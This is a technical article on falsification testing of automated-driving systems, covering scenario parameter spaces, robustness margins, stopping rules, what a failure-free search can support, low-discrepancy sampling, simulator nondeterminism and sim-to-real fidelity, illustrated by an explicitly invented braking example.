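# Coverage and stopping criteria for falsification searches over scenario parameter spaces

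## What a search for counterexamples does, and three claims it might support

Falsification is a testing method in which a computer searches for conditions that make a system violate a stated requirement. Engineers use it on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical, such as an aircraft, a medical device or a car. For a driving system, the conditions include light, rain, and the speeds and positions of other road users. The tests run in simulation because a search may need hundreds or thousands of trials, and the most useful ones end in a crash. A successful search finds a counterexample, which is one combination of conditions under which the simulated car violates the requirement.

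When a search finds a counterexample, engineers can replay it, examine the camera's output and repair the fault. A search that finds none is much harder to interpret. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on the search for dangerous driving scenarios and lists coverage, meaning how much of the space of possible scenarios has been tried, among the open research issues.

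### From a scenario to a space of parameters

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps into the road in the rain". A logical scenario replaces the words with measurable quantities and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every quantity, and only concrete scenarios can be run in a simulator. *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique* (2020) gives a pedestrian example in which the logical scenario allows car speeds between 50 and 100 km/h and walking speeds between 1 and 2 metres per second. One concrete scenario within those ranges has a car speed of 60 km/h and a walking speed of 1.1 metres per second. Adding a pass-or-fail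 criterion makes that concrete scenario a test case.

In the notation of *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the template assigns an interval $[a_i, b_i]$ to each parameter, and a concrete scenario picks one value $x_i$ from each interval. All allowed combinations together form the scenario parameter space. With $n$ independent parameters it is a box,

$$X = [a_1,b_1]\times\dots\times[a_n,b_n],$$

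and a concrete scenario is a single point $x$ in that box. Menzel and colleagues also allow conditions that link parameters (an overtaking car must be faster than the car it overtakes), which cut pieces out of the box. The template may carry probability distributions too. A distribution that describes how often each combination occurs in real driving is the exposure distribution.

"The system passed the pedestrian scenario" may mean that it passed at one point in the template, which one simulation can establish, or that it passes at every point. Because the parameter ranges are continuous, no finite number of passing simulations can establish that it passes everywhere without a further assumption.

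Even a coarse version of the space is usually too large to test completely. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) simulated a pedestrian walking out between parked cars. They let 16 quantities vary, including the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, the walking speed and the presence of fog. Even with only four values for each of the three continuous quantities, there are about 31 billion combinations. Simulating them all at one minute each would take about 59,000 years. Each search in the study was limited to 200 simulations.

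### The margin and the search loop

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as finding an input whose simulated outcome violates the safety property. Random guessing is valid but slow when failures are rare, because a "pass" doesn't show where to look next. Most methods therefore compute a margin from each simulation, called robustness in the formal literature. The margin is negative when the run violates the requirement and grows as the run moves further from violation. For collision avoidance, a common choice is the miss distance, which is the gap at closest approach.

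A small case from Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, shows the arithmetic. A simulated car with automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 during the first 20 seconds. The margin is

$$\rho = 120 - \max_{0\le t\le 20}\text{speed}(t).$$

Seven numbers set the throttle over time and three set the brake, so the search space has ten dimensions. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards gives a margin of +0.42. The car passes 120 soon after the window closes, which the requirement permits. Full throttle throughout gives a margin of −0.21, so it is a counterexample. A pass-or-fail verdict would not distinguish the first run, which nearly failed, from a run in which the car never moves, where the margin is 120.

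Longer requirements follow the same pattern. If a condition must hold at all times, the margin is its value at the worst moment. If it must hold eventually, the margin is its value at the best moment. If two conditions must both hold, the margin is the smaller of their two margins. Falsification then becomes the problem of minimising the margin $\rho(x)$ over $x$ in $X$, and the search stops as soon as the margin falls below zero.

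The loop itself is short:

1. Choose values for all open parameters.
2. Run the simulation.
3. Compute the margin.
4. If it is negative, report the counterexample. Otherwise store the values with their margin and return to step 1, until the search budget is spent or some other stopping rule, stated beforehand, applies.

Methods differ mainly in step 1. A random search ignores the stored margins, while a directed search uses them to choose the next simulation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model to make this choice, and also gave it the names of the inputs and outputs. The model needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, and on six it typically found a counterexample at the first attempt, when there were no stored margins to use.

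The margin can change abruptly when the system relies on a camera. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, tested an emergency braking system that used an image classifier to recognise a stationary car more than 30 metres away. They scaled the car's sideways position, its distance and the picture's brightness to run from 0 to 1. At 27 miles per hour and 45 metres, with the car in the middle of the picture, the margin was −23.86. Moving the car to one side and changing nothing else raised the margin to +9.09, because the classifier now recognised the car.

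They also found a picture that a second classifier got wrong although it got the neighbouring pictures right. The error was harmless because it occurred at a distance of 4.88 metres, where the braking system does not use the classifier. A perception error does not necessarily violate the requirement, so a search has to compute its margin from whatever the requirement is about. Such an isolated error is still a warning, because when all the nearby cases pass by a wide margin, a directed search has nothing to guide it to the failure.

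### An invented example

The arithmetic from here on uses one invented example, with no real vehicle or measurements behind it. A car with camera-based emergency braking approaches a pedestrian crossing the road. Five parameters can vary: sun elevation, rain, the contrast of the pedestrian's clothing against the background, walking speed and vehicle speed. Each is scaled from 0 to 1 over its allowed range. One simulation takes one minute. The car must stay at least half a metre from the pedestrian, so the margin is the closest distance in metres minus 0.5. A closest distance of 2.1 metres gives a margin of +1.6, and one of 0.2 metres gives −0.3.

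The system has a fault that the testers do not know about. When sun elevation, rain and contrast each fall within a particular band 0.1 wide, the camera misses the pedestrian, whatever the two speeds. The failing share, meaning the fraction of the space in which the system violates the requirement, is

$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1\times 1\times 1 = 0.001.$$

### What a search without finds might support

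Suppose that the testers spend their budget and every margin is positive. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, posed the question that follows: may anyone conclude that the system is safe, or at least that it is likely to be safe? They called it an important open question and argued that falsification cannot enter assurance procedures without a positive answer. The difficulty, in their account, comes from the very thing that makes these methods fast. A directed search concentrates its simulations where it expects trouble, so the points it has visited are not a fair sample of the space. (Their own answer, an algorithm called Part-X, estimates the failing share and where the failures lie.)

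Some tools make no claim about the system when they find no counterexample. The algorithm in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) stops when it finds a valid counterexample or runs out of time. If it runs out of time, it declares failure, which means only that the search failed and supports no conclusion about the system.

People who do draw a conclusion usually mean one of three claims, here from the strongest to the weakest:

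- No counterexample exists anywhere in the space (the absence claim).
- The failing share is at most $p$, with a stated confidence (the share claim).
- This method, with this budget, found no counterexample (the search record).

All of them concern the simulated system, within the chosen ranges and under the chosen requirement. They commit their author to very different things.

Readers tend to take "we found no failures" as the absence claim. That claim is stronger than saying the failing share is zero, because an isolated failing point has no volume and so adds nothing to the share. Corso and colleagues note that proving absence for a black box, a system whose inner workings the tester does not know or cannot analyse, may take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples. Klischat (2023), in *Generating Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Motion Planning Algorithms of Autonomous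 Vehicles*, likewise distinguishes testing, which gives no strict guarantee, from formal methods, which can give one under assumptions about how other road users behave. Simulation can support the absence claim, but only with a known limit on how fast the margin can change and a sample of low dispersion, meaning one that leaves no point of the space far from a simulated one. The braking system of Dreossi and colleagues suggests that such a limit may be hard to justify for a camera.

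The share claim allows some failures but limits their share. It requires a confirmatory sample, meaning simulations drawn independently from a declared distribution, without regard to earlier results. In the invented example, if 299 simulations drawn uniformly at random all passed, they would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failing share is at most 1%, because a larger share would produce 299 passes in a row less than one time in twenty. Running them would take about five hours of computing. The claim would be correct here, since the true share is 0.1%, even though counterexamples exist.

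Any claim about the failing share has to specify the distribution used to measure it. A failing share of 0.001 by volume is larger under the exposure distribution if the three bands describe common weather and clothing, and smaller if they describe something rare. Corso and colleagues treat estimating the probability of failure under a model of the real environment as a separate task from falsification, and they connect only the estimation task with acceptance and certification.

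The search record can be true while the absence claim is false. In the invented example, each random simulation misses the failing region with probability 0.999, so 200 of them all miss it with probability $0.999^{200}\approx 0.82$. About four in five such searches would accurately report finding no failures even though the fault exists.

A larger budget does not necessarily help. Suppose the testers try every combination of the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for each parameter, which takes 3,125 simulations and 52 hours. If the failing band of sun elevation runs from 0.30 to 0.40, none of those simulations falls within it, and repeating them all would not change that. The same number of random draws would have had about a 96% chance of hitting the failing region.

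A directed search could also do badly here. Outside the failing region, the margin may depend mostly on vehicle speed, because braking from a higher speed takes more room. The search would then favour high speeds, even though they are no closer to the failing region than low speeds.

Searches also miss failures of this kind on benchmarks that were not designed to show it. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four falsification algorithms on control systems with AI components. Each algorithm found no counterexample on at least one system where another algorithm found one. The record of each such search was accurate but gave the false impression that the system had no counterexample.

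The record omits how likely the search was to succeed. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing as the view that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have exposed a flaw had there been one. For a search, the relevant number is the detection rate, which is the probability that one complete run finds a counterexample known to exist. In the invented example, the detection rate is zero for the grid, 18% for 200 random simulations and 95% for 3,000. Mayo might accept the search with 3,000 simulations as a severe test, though only for a fault of this size. If the failing region had a tenth of the volume, 3,000 simulations would have a 26% chance of finding it.

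## Fixing the parameters, their ranges and the measure of failure

The detection rates in the invented example all assume a failing share of 0.001. That share depends on both the car's fault and the parameter space the testers chose. With other parameters, ranges or scales, the same car would have a different failing share, and the same 3,000 simulations would have a different chance of finding the fault.

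### Parameters and ranges

Every scenario fixes far more conditions than it varies. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tests emergency braking for a pedestrian with three parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross. It does not vary light, rain or clothing, so even an exhaustive search of that space could not reveal a fault that appears only under a low sun. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) varies five parameters, chosen for their direct influence on collision risk. That criterion suits a test of braking, but a test of perception also needs the parameters that change the image.

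Suppose the testers in the invented example fix rain at a single value. If that value is outside the failing band, the failing share is zero and no search can find the fault. If it is inside, the failing share is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, ten times the original figure. Either result holds only for that amount of rain.

Ranges have a similar effect. Suppose the testers double the range of sun elevation by adding only high sun, which never triggers the fault. The failing band now covers a twentieth of the range, so the failing share halves to 0.0005 although the car is no safer. Because testers can lower the failing share by adding easy conditions, the ranges need a justification from outside the test. Sorokin and colleagues took theirs from earlier studies and preliminary experiments, which is reasonable for comparing search methods but would be weak support for a safety claim. ISO 21448, a standard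 for hazards that can arise even when no component has broken, offers a better basis for choosing ranges. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise it as requiring tests to address the scenarios that the system can reasonably be expected to meet during its lifetime.

### One parameter on two scales

Take a single parameter, the light falling on the road, with a range from 1 to 10,000 lux. Suppose that the camera misses the pedestrian whenever the light is below 10 lux. On a linear scale the failing share is

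$$\frac{10-1}{10{,}000-1}\approx 0.0009.$$

On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same length, it is

$$\frac{\log_{10}10-\log_{10}1}{\log_{10}10{,}000-\log_{10}1}=\frac{1}{4}.$$

If the testers draw 299 values uniformly on the linear scale, there is a 76% chance that every simulation passes. They could then claim, with 95% confidence, that the failing share is at most 1%, which is true on that scale. On the logarithmic scale, the same camera fails over a quarter of the range, and a few dozen uniform draws would almost certainly include a failure.

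For a quantity such as illuminance, which spans several powers of ten, a logarithmic scale is usually better for a search because it samples the dark end as heavily as the bright end. The share of the range that fails still depends on the choice of scale. Weighting by an exposure distribution removes this dependence, since the proportion of driving below 10 lux is the same on any scale. A claim that the range contains no failures is also unaffected, because rescaling neither creates nor removes counterexamples.

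Scale also determines which points count as neighbours, and many directed searches rely on neighbours having similar margins. Values of 1 and 10 lux are less than a thousandth of the range apart on the linear scale but a quarter of it apart on the logarithmic scale.

### Combinations

Separate probability distributions for each parameter in a scenario template are not enough to determine the failing share. Suppose a failure requires sun elevation, rain and contrast all to be within their failing bands, and each is within its band 10% of the time in real driving. If the three are independent, the failing share is 0.001. If rain is in its band for half of the time that the sun is in its band, and contrast is independent of both, the share is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005. If rain is in its band for only 1% of that time, the share is 0.0001. The highest and lowest of these shares differ by a factor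 of fifty, although each parameter's own distribution is the same in every case.

Some combinations of parameter values cannot occur, and the simplest remedy is to choose ranges that exclude them. In a highway scenario with eleven parameters, Sorokin and colleagues let the minimum target speed vary from 10 to 15 metres per second and the maximum from 20 to 25, so the minimum can never exceed the maximum. Other combinations need an explicit rule to exclude them. A car travelling at 14 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead and stays in the lane, braking cannot prevent the collision, even with a perfect camera. A directed search that is allowed to use such points will converge on them and report failures that provide no information about perception.

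*Dynasto* (2026) deals with this by recording only valid failures, which it then groups to remove near-duplicates. The rule for validity should be written down before the search starts, because an exclusion added after a failure is found is hard to distinguish from an attempt to excuse that failure. Exclusions also change the denominator of the failing share. If a fifth of the box is impossible and the failing region lies entirely in the rest, the failing share rises from 0.001 to 0.00125.

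### A margin for a camera

The easiest margin to compute for a camera is the number of frames in which it misses the pedestrian, but this count treats all frames alike. Thirty misses scattered over a long approach may do no harm, whereas thirty in a row at 20 frames per second leave the car without a detection for 1.5 seconds. At 14 metres per second, the car travels 21 metres in that time.

The time of first detection is a more relevant measure because testers can compare it with the last moment at which braking would prevent a collision. But a detector that finds the pedestrian early and then loses her still scores well.

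The closest distance between the car and the pedestrian, measured in closed loop (with the camera, planning software and brakes all working together), follows directly from a requirement not to hit anyone, but it also has flaws. A pedestrian who brushes past a car that has already stopped brings the distance close to zero, so Sorokin and colleagues count a failure only if the car is within one metre of the pedestrian and still moving. The distance can also be large by luck, when the camera never detects the pedestrian but she has left the lane before the car arrives.

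For a requirement about collisions, the closed-loop distance should decide whether a run passes, and the other measures can help steer the search. Sorokin and colleagues also separate these two jobs, using a continuous quantity for steering and a pass-or-fail rule for the verdict. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives a reason to separate them, having found that searches guided by stand-in measures of danger were not accurate enough to reproduce failure situations. Composite scores can be worse. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested whether driving agents go through gaps that are wide enough and stop at blocked ones. One agent had the fourth-highest driving score, 71.8, but the lowest decision accuracy of all the driving agents, 0.26.

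Yes/no verdicts cannot guide a search, since they don't show which of 200 passes came closest to failing. Even a continuous margin can stop being informative when detection switches on or off, as in the braking system of Dreossi and colleagues. In the earlier example, the car needs 14 metres to stop. Suppose its camera either detects a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead or never detects her. With detection, the car stops 16 metres short, and the margin is 16 − 0.5 = +15.5. If the contrast falls slightly and the detector's confidence drops below its threshold, the car doesn't brake and the margin is −0.5. No level of contrast gives a margin in between, so the margin doesn't show that a failure is near. If the testers can read the detector's confidence, they can use it as a second guide, since it may decline gradually before it crosses the threshold, though this isn't guaranteed.

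### When the same parameters give different results

All of this assumes that each point has one margin. The definition of a logical scenario in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by requiring deterministic models, but driving simulators aren't always deterministic. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between repeated runs with the same starting conditions in CARLA, an open-source simulator that runs on a game engine.

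Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often such variation changes a test result. They ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each, with the same driving system throughout. Each scenario was a route of about 150 metres with one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian emerging from between parked cars. In 96 of the 220 (43.6%), the number of violations of at least one requirement differed between runs. In 46 of those, the ten runs produced three or more different patterns of violations. They also tested MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, with another driving system and simpler scenarios, and results differed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

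These figures count any change in the number of violations, so a scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others is included even though it fails every time. Collisions with other vehicles varied much more than collisions with pedestrians, although the average for pedestrians includes scenarios built around other events. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the recorded runs began to differ within the first three observations, which suggests that the differences come from how CARLA sets up a scene.

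Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguished "soft" flakiness, where the margin varies between runs, from "hard" flakiness, where the verdict flips between pass and fail. They studied five combinations of simulator and driving system, running each test ten times. The share of tests whose verdict flipped depended on the requirement. Across the setups, the highest share for any requirement ranged from 1% in a simple lane-keeping setup to 74% in the worst one. Two of the team watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found something physically impossible in only one, where the streets disappeared. The others showed unstable control or small differences in driving, so testers can't discard the odd runs as glitches.

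Some randomness is deliberate, as when simulated drivers choose their actions by chance. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of chance events, makes such a run repeatable. The seed can also serve as an extra parameter, as in Sorokin and colleagues' highway scenario, where a seed from 0 to 99 set the behaviour of the surrounding traffic. A counterexample then consists of the seed and the other parameter values. However, traffic under seed 42 need not resemble traffic under seed 43, so a directed search cannot use the result for one seed to predict the results for neighbouring seeds.

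Fixing the seed may not make results repeatable. *Beyond Infraction Scores* reports five CARLA runs with the same scenario and seed that produced two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision and diverged afterwards. All five would have failed a requirement that forbids any collision, which is a good reason to stop computing the margin at first contact.

Where repeated runs at the same point $x$ still give different results, the point has a probability of failure $q(x)$, and "failure at this point" could mean that at least one run failed or that most did. *Beyond Infraction Scores* places the boundary where the observed failure rate crosses one half. If one run in five ends in a collision, ten runs will include at least one collision 89% of the time, so the point will usually fail by the first definition and almost never by the second. The second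 is too lenient for a safety requirement. The first becomes stricter with every added run, so the number of runs has to be part of the definition. Reporting the failure rate itself, such as two failures in ten runs, avoids the problem.

The share claim still holds under this randomness. If each of the 299 simulations uses a new random point and an independent run, the result bounds the average of $q(x)$ over the space. In the invented example, if the fault appears in only half of the runs inside the failing region, that average is 0.0005, although the points that can fail fill 0.001 of the space.

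With a fixed number of simulations, repeating every point means testing fewer points. If the fault shows up half the time, 3,000 single runs at different points have a 78% chance of finding it, while ten runs at each of 300 points have a 26% chance. Amini and colleagues found more failures by repeating, but they used ten times as many simulations. In one setup, with the distance to other cars as the margin, ten runs per test exposed 66 failing tests and single runs exposed 19. It makes more sense to measure the variation on a small sample first, then repeat only the points with low margins. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend a preliminary check of at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each, which would take at least five hours at one minute per run.

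### From the simulated picture to a real camera

Whether a test passes or fails can also depend on the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows one lane-keeping system that failed on a road in two simulators and passed on the same road in a third.

Sorokin and colleagues measured such disagreement on a larger scale. They ran 592 scenarios in both a simple simulator and a detailed one, using two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Most of these matching results were passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. When the results differed, the simple simulator had usually missed a failure. In the Autoware Mini tests, it gave the driving software the true positions of obstacles, so sensing faults could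 not occur.

Their tool uses a classifier to predict from the scenario parameters whether the two simulators will agree, and it runs the less detailed one only when the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8. In three-hour searches of the pedestrian scenario, it found an average of 247 failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, compared with 76 for searches that used only the detailed simulator. Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues also treat the search for critical scenarios as a problem of combining levels of simulation detail in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*.

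Screening scenarios in a simple simulator before running them in a detailed one is a good way to find failures, but a poor basis for claiming that there are none. Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and had never been run in the detailed one, then ran them in the detailed one. In the pedestrian case 20% were missed failures, and in the highway case 16%. A search record therefore has to state which simulator produced each pass. The detailed simulator is itself only an approximation of real driving. In the pedestrian case the car also detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so the study provides little evidence about cameras.

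*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network that gives similar outputs for a real camera image and a synthetic copy relies on the same parts of both. Ten image generators each made copies of 96 real street scenes. Three fixed networks processed the images. One predicted a steering angle, one marked the drivable area and one marked the lane lines. To find the parts of an image that a network relied on, the researchers searched for a small change to the image that would shift the network's output by a set amount. They mapped the pixels that changed and compared the maps for the real and synthetic images.

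Of 2,880 comparisons, 426 (14.8%) ranked high on image similarity and output agreement, yet also ranked high on the difference between the maps. Chance alone would have produced 13.5%, so the count by itself is weak evidence of a systematic effect. The rank correlations between output agreement and map difference are more informative. If matching outputs implied matching evidence, the maps would differ less when the outputs agreed more, but the correlations were all close to zero (+0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines).

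A control experiment showed that the method can detect a shift in the evidence a network relies on. The researchers trained one copy of the steering network to rely on a small patch planted in the picture, while another copy still relied on the road. At the same level of output agreement, the first copy's map differed from the original network's about twice as much as the second copy's did.

The study's generators were diffusion models, which build a picture out of random noise, but a driving simulator renders its images differently. None of the three networks detects pedestrians, and for two of them a second method of locating the evidence agreed only weakly with the first. The study also does not show how often a simulated test misleads. It still undercuts a common argument for trusting such a test, which is that the network's outputs match on real and simulated pictures. A network may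 pass in simulation because of a visual cue that real streets lack, or fail because of a flaw in the rendering.

A direct way to check the simulator is to recreate some of the simulated passes and failures on a test track with the real camera, but this tests the simulator only at the chosen points. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the road testing needed to validate driver assistance and automated driving, and found none that could fully replace road testing.

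## Sampling the space evenly, and when an even sample proves that no failure exists

After settling the parameters, their ranges and the margin, the testers must choose which points to simulate. The simplest plan is to spread the points evenly and ignore the margins until all the simulations have run. "Evenly" can mean two things, and a sample that is even in one sense can be uneven in the other. In the first sense, each box in the space contains a share of the points roughly proportional to its volume, which makes averages accurate. In the second, every point in the space is close to a simulated one, which is needed to show that no failure exists.

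### Grids and Latin hypercubes

A grid takes $k$ values on each of $n$ axes and simulates all $k^n$ combinations. The 3,125-point grid in the invented example (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on each axis) missed the fault for one position of the sun band. To see whether this was bad luck, suppose each failing band is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 0.9. A band 0.1 wide contains the value 0.25 if it starts between 0.15 and 0.25, and likewise for 0.5 and 0.75. The values 0 and 1 add almost nothing, because only a band lying exactly against the edge contains them. The grid therefore has a value inside a given band with probability 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, and inside all three with probability 1/27, or about 4%, compared with the 96% for the same number of uniform random points.

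The grid does so badly because the two speeds have no effect on this fault. The grid contains only 125 distinct settings of sun, rain and contrast, each repeated at 25 combinations of the two speeds. Every random point has its own setting of those three parameters, so the random sample contains 3,125 distinct settings.

Moving the grid values to the centres of five equal cells (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) raises the chance of finding the fault to $(5/9)^3$, about 17%, without adding simulations. Ten cell-centred values per axis would find it wherever it lay, but that takes 100,000 simulations, or 69 days.

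A Latin hypercube sample removes the repetition. To draw $N$ points, the testers divide each axis into $N$ equal intervals and use each interval once, pairing the intervals of different axes at random. With four points and two parameters, for example, the first parameter might take its intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the second in the order 2, 4, 1, 3. The sample covers each parameter, taken alone, almost perfectly. With 3,125 points, about 312 fall within the failing band of sun elevation, and the same holds for rain and contrast.

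However, a Latin hypercube does not control how the intervals of different parameters combine. The random pairing could even put all the points on a diagonal, though this is very unlikely with more than a few points. For a fault that depends on three parameters at once, a Latin hypercube of 3,125 points has about a 96% chance of finding it, no better than independent random points. A Latin hypercube is a good choice when a single parameter causes most failures.

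### Halton and Sobol sequences

Halton sequences spread points evenly over combinations of parameters as well. Each axis has its own prime number as a base. To get the coordinate of point $i$ on an axis, write $i$ in that axis's base, reverse the digits and put them after "0.". In base 2, the number 6 is 110, which reverses to 0.011, or 3/8. In base 3 it is 20, which reverses to 0.02, or 2/9. With these two bases, the sixth point is therefore (3/8, 2/9).

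| $i$ | Base 2 | Reversed | Base 3 | Reversed | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | (1/2, 1/3) |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.2 | (1/4, 2/3) |
| 3 | 11 | 0.11 | 10 | 0.01 | (3/4, 1/9) |
| 4 | 100 | 0.001 | 11 | 0.11 | (1/8, 4/9) |
| 5 | 101 | 0.101 | 12 | 0.21 | (5/8, 7/9) |
| 6 | 110 | 0.011 | 20 | 0.02 | (3/8, 2/9) |

Reversing the digits makes the last digit of $i$, which changes at every step, the most important digit of the coordinate. Successive points therefore jump between distant parts of the axis, and later points fill the gaps. The testers can stop at any time and still have a fairly even sample. By contrast, a cell-centred grid with six values per axis has no points in common with one that has five, so testers who switched from five to six could not reuse their earlier simulations in the new grid.

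The construction also guarantees that a large enough sample will hit a failing region of a given size. Cutting three axes with bases 2, 3 and 5 into 32, 27 and 25 equal slices makes 21,600 boxes, each of which contains exactly one of the first 21,600 Halton points. Every slice is less than 0.05 wide, so a band 0.1 wide always contains a complete slice. If sun, rain and contrast have these bases, 21,600 simulations (15 days) are certain to hit the failing region, wherever it lies. If they have bases 5, 7 and 11 instead, the same guarantee requires 25 × 49 × 121 = 148,225 simulations. Giving the smallest bases to the parameters most suspected of causing failures therefore reduces the number of simulations needed.

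When there are many parameters, the later axes need large bases, which spread the early points unevenly. The ninth and tenth axes use the primes 23 and 29, so the first 22 points have coordinates $i/23$ and $i/29$ on those axes and lie on a straight line in the plane they span.

Sobol sequences avoid large bases by using base 2 on every axis. The first coordinate is found by reversing the binary digits of the point's index, as in a Halton sequence, and each further coordinate is found by first mixing the digits with a fixed rule specific to that axis. In two dimensions the first four points are (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4). Each quarter of the square contains one of them, as does each vertical or horizontal strip a quarter wide. This balance is exact only when the number of points is a power of two, so a budget of 4,096 suits a Sobol sequence better than one of 3,125.

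Halton and Sobol points are not independent random draws, so they cannot serve as the confirmatory sample that the share claim requires, however many of them pass.

### Discrepancy and dispersion

Star discrepancy measures how fairly a sample treats boxes that have one corner at the origin. For $N$ points in the unit box,

$$D^*_N=\sup_{t\in[0,1]^n}\left|\frac{\#\{i: x_i\in[0,t_1)\times\dots\times[0,t_n)\}}{N}-t_1t_2\cdots t_n\right|.$$

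The first term is the share of points in the box and the second is the box's volume. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the name "star-discrepancy" for the maximum over all sub-boxes, a stricter measure that can be up to $2^n$ times as large. Because definitions vary, anyone who reports a discrepancy as a coverage score should say which family of boxes it refers to.

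Dispersion is the radius of the largest gap,

$$h=\max_{x\in X}\,\min_{i}\,\lVert x-x_i\rVert_\infty ,$$

where the distance between two points is the largest difference in any one coordinate. A cell-centred grid with $k$ values per axis has $h = 1/(2k)$, and no other arrangement of $k^n$ points can do better.

The cell-centred grid of 3,125 points has the lowest possible dispersion, 0.1, but a high star discrepancy. A box that runs from 0 to just above 0.9 on every axis contains all of the grid's points but only $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of the volume, so the star discrepancy is at least 0.41. For 3,125 random points, the star discrepancy is usually a few hundredths, but the gaps are larger than the grid's. The median distance from any given corner of the space to the nearest random point is about 0.19, and the largest such distance across all 32 corners of the five-dimensional space is usually greater.

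Low discrepancy is valuable for averages, and the Koksma–Hlawka inequality says how valuable:

$$\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(x_i)-\int_{[0,1]^n} f(x)\,dx\right|\le V(f)\,D^*_N .$$

The left side is the error from using the sample average of a function $f$ instead of its true average over the space. $V(f)$, the Hardy-Krause variation of $f$, measures how much $f$ rises and falls, including changes that appear only when several parameters vary at once.

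Suppose $f$ is the margin, and the fault lowers it from +1.6 to −0.5 metres inside the failing region. The region fills 0.001 of the space, so the fault changes the average margin by about two millimetres. An estimate of the average that is accurate to a centimetre could not detect this change.

Setting $f = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a pass makes the average equal to the failing share, but this rarely helps. If the failing region has a slanted or curved boundary, $V(f)$ is generally infinite and the bound gives no information. If the region is a box, finding no failures shows only that its volume is no larger than the discrepancy taken over all boxes. With a discrepancy of 0.01, the sample could miss a failing box ten times the size of the one in the example.

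A tester also can't rely on the theoretical rate at which discrepancy falls. For Halton points, discrepancy is at most proportional to $(\ln N)^n/N$, which is lower than for random sampling once $N$ is large enough. With 3,125 points in five dimensions, that expression is about 11 before applying the constant factor, although discrepancy can never exceed 1.

### Even sampling of what a camera sees

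Dreossi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied these sequences to vehicle perception in the braking study described earlier. They first reduced the space they had to sample by simulating the car with an imaginary classifier that was always right, then with one that was always wrong. Where the car passed with both or failed with both, the real classifier could not change the result. They therefore needed pictures only from the remaining combinations of speed and distance, the "region of uncertainty".

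They then used a lattice sequence, another low-discrepancy construction, to sample 1,000 pictures of a car on a desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. Point $i$ of $m$ has the coordinates $i/m$ and the fractional parts of $i\alpha_1$ and $i\alpha_2$, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are irrational. The sample showed that AlexNet, one of the two image classifiers, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. It also revealed the isolated error in the other classifier, Inception-v3, that proved harmless to the braking system.

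The group ran candidates from the region of uncertainty through the full simulation. At 25 miles per hour and 40 metres, a picture that AlexNet misclassified led to a collision, with a margin of −24.60. Three other candidates passed, including one at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres with a margin of +9.93. In a second simulator, the group sampled pictures of a cow on the road using a Halton sequence and a grid. Both samples revealed the same cluster of errors, and one also contained an isolated error. Most of the misclassified pictures led to a collision in simulation.

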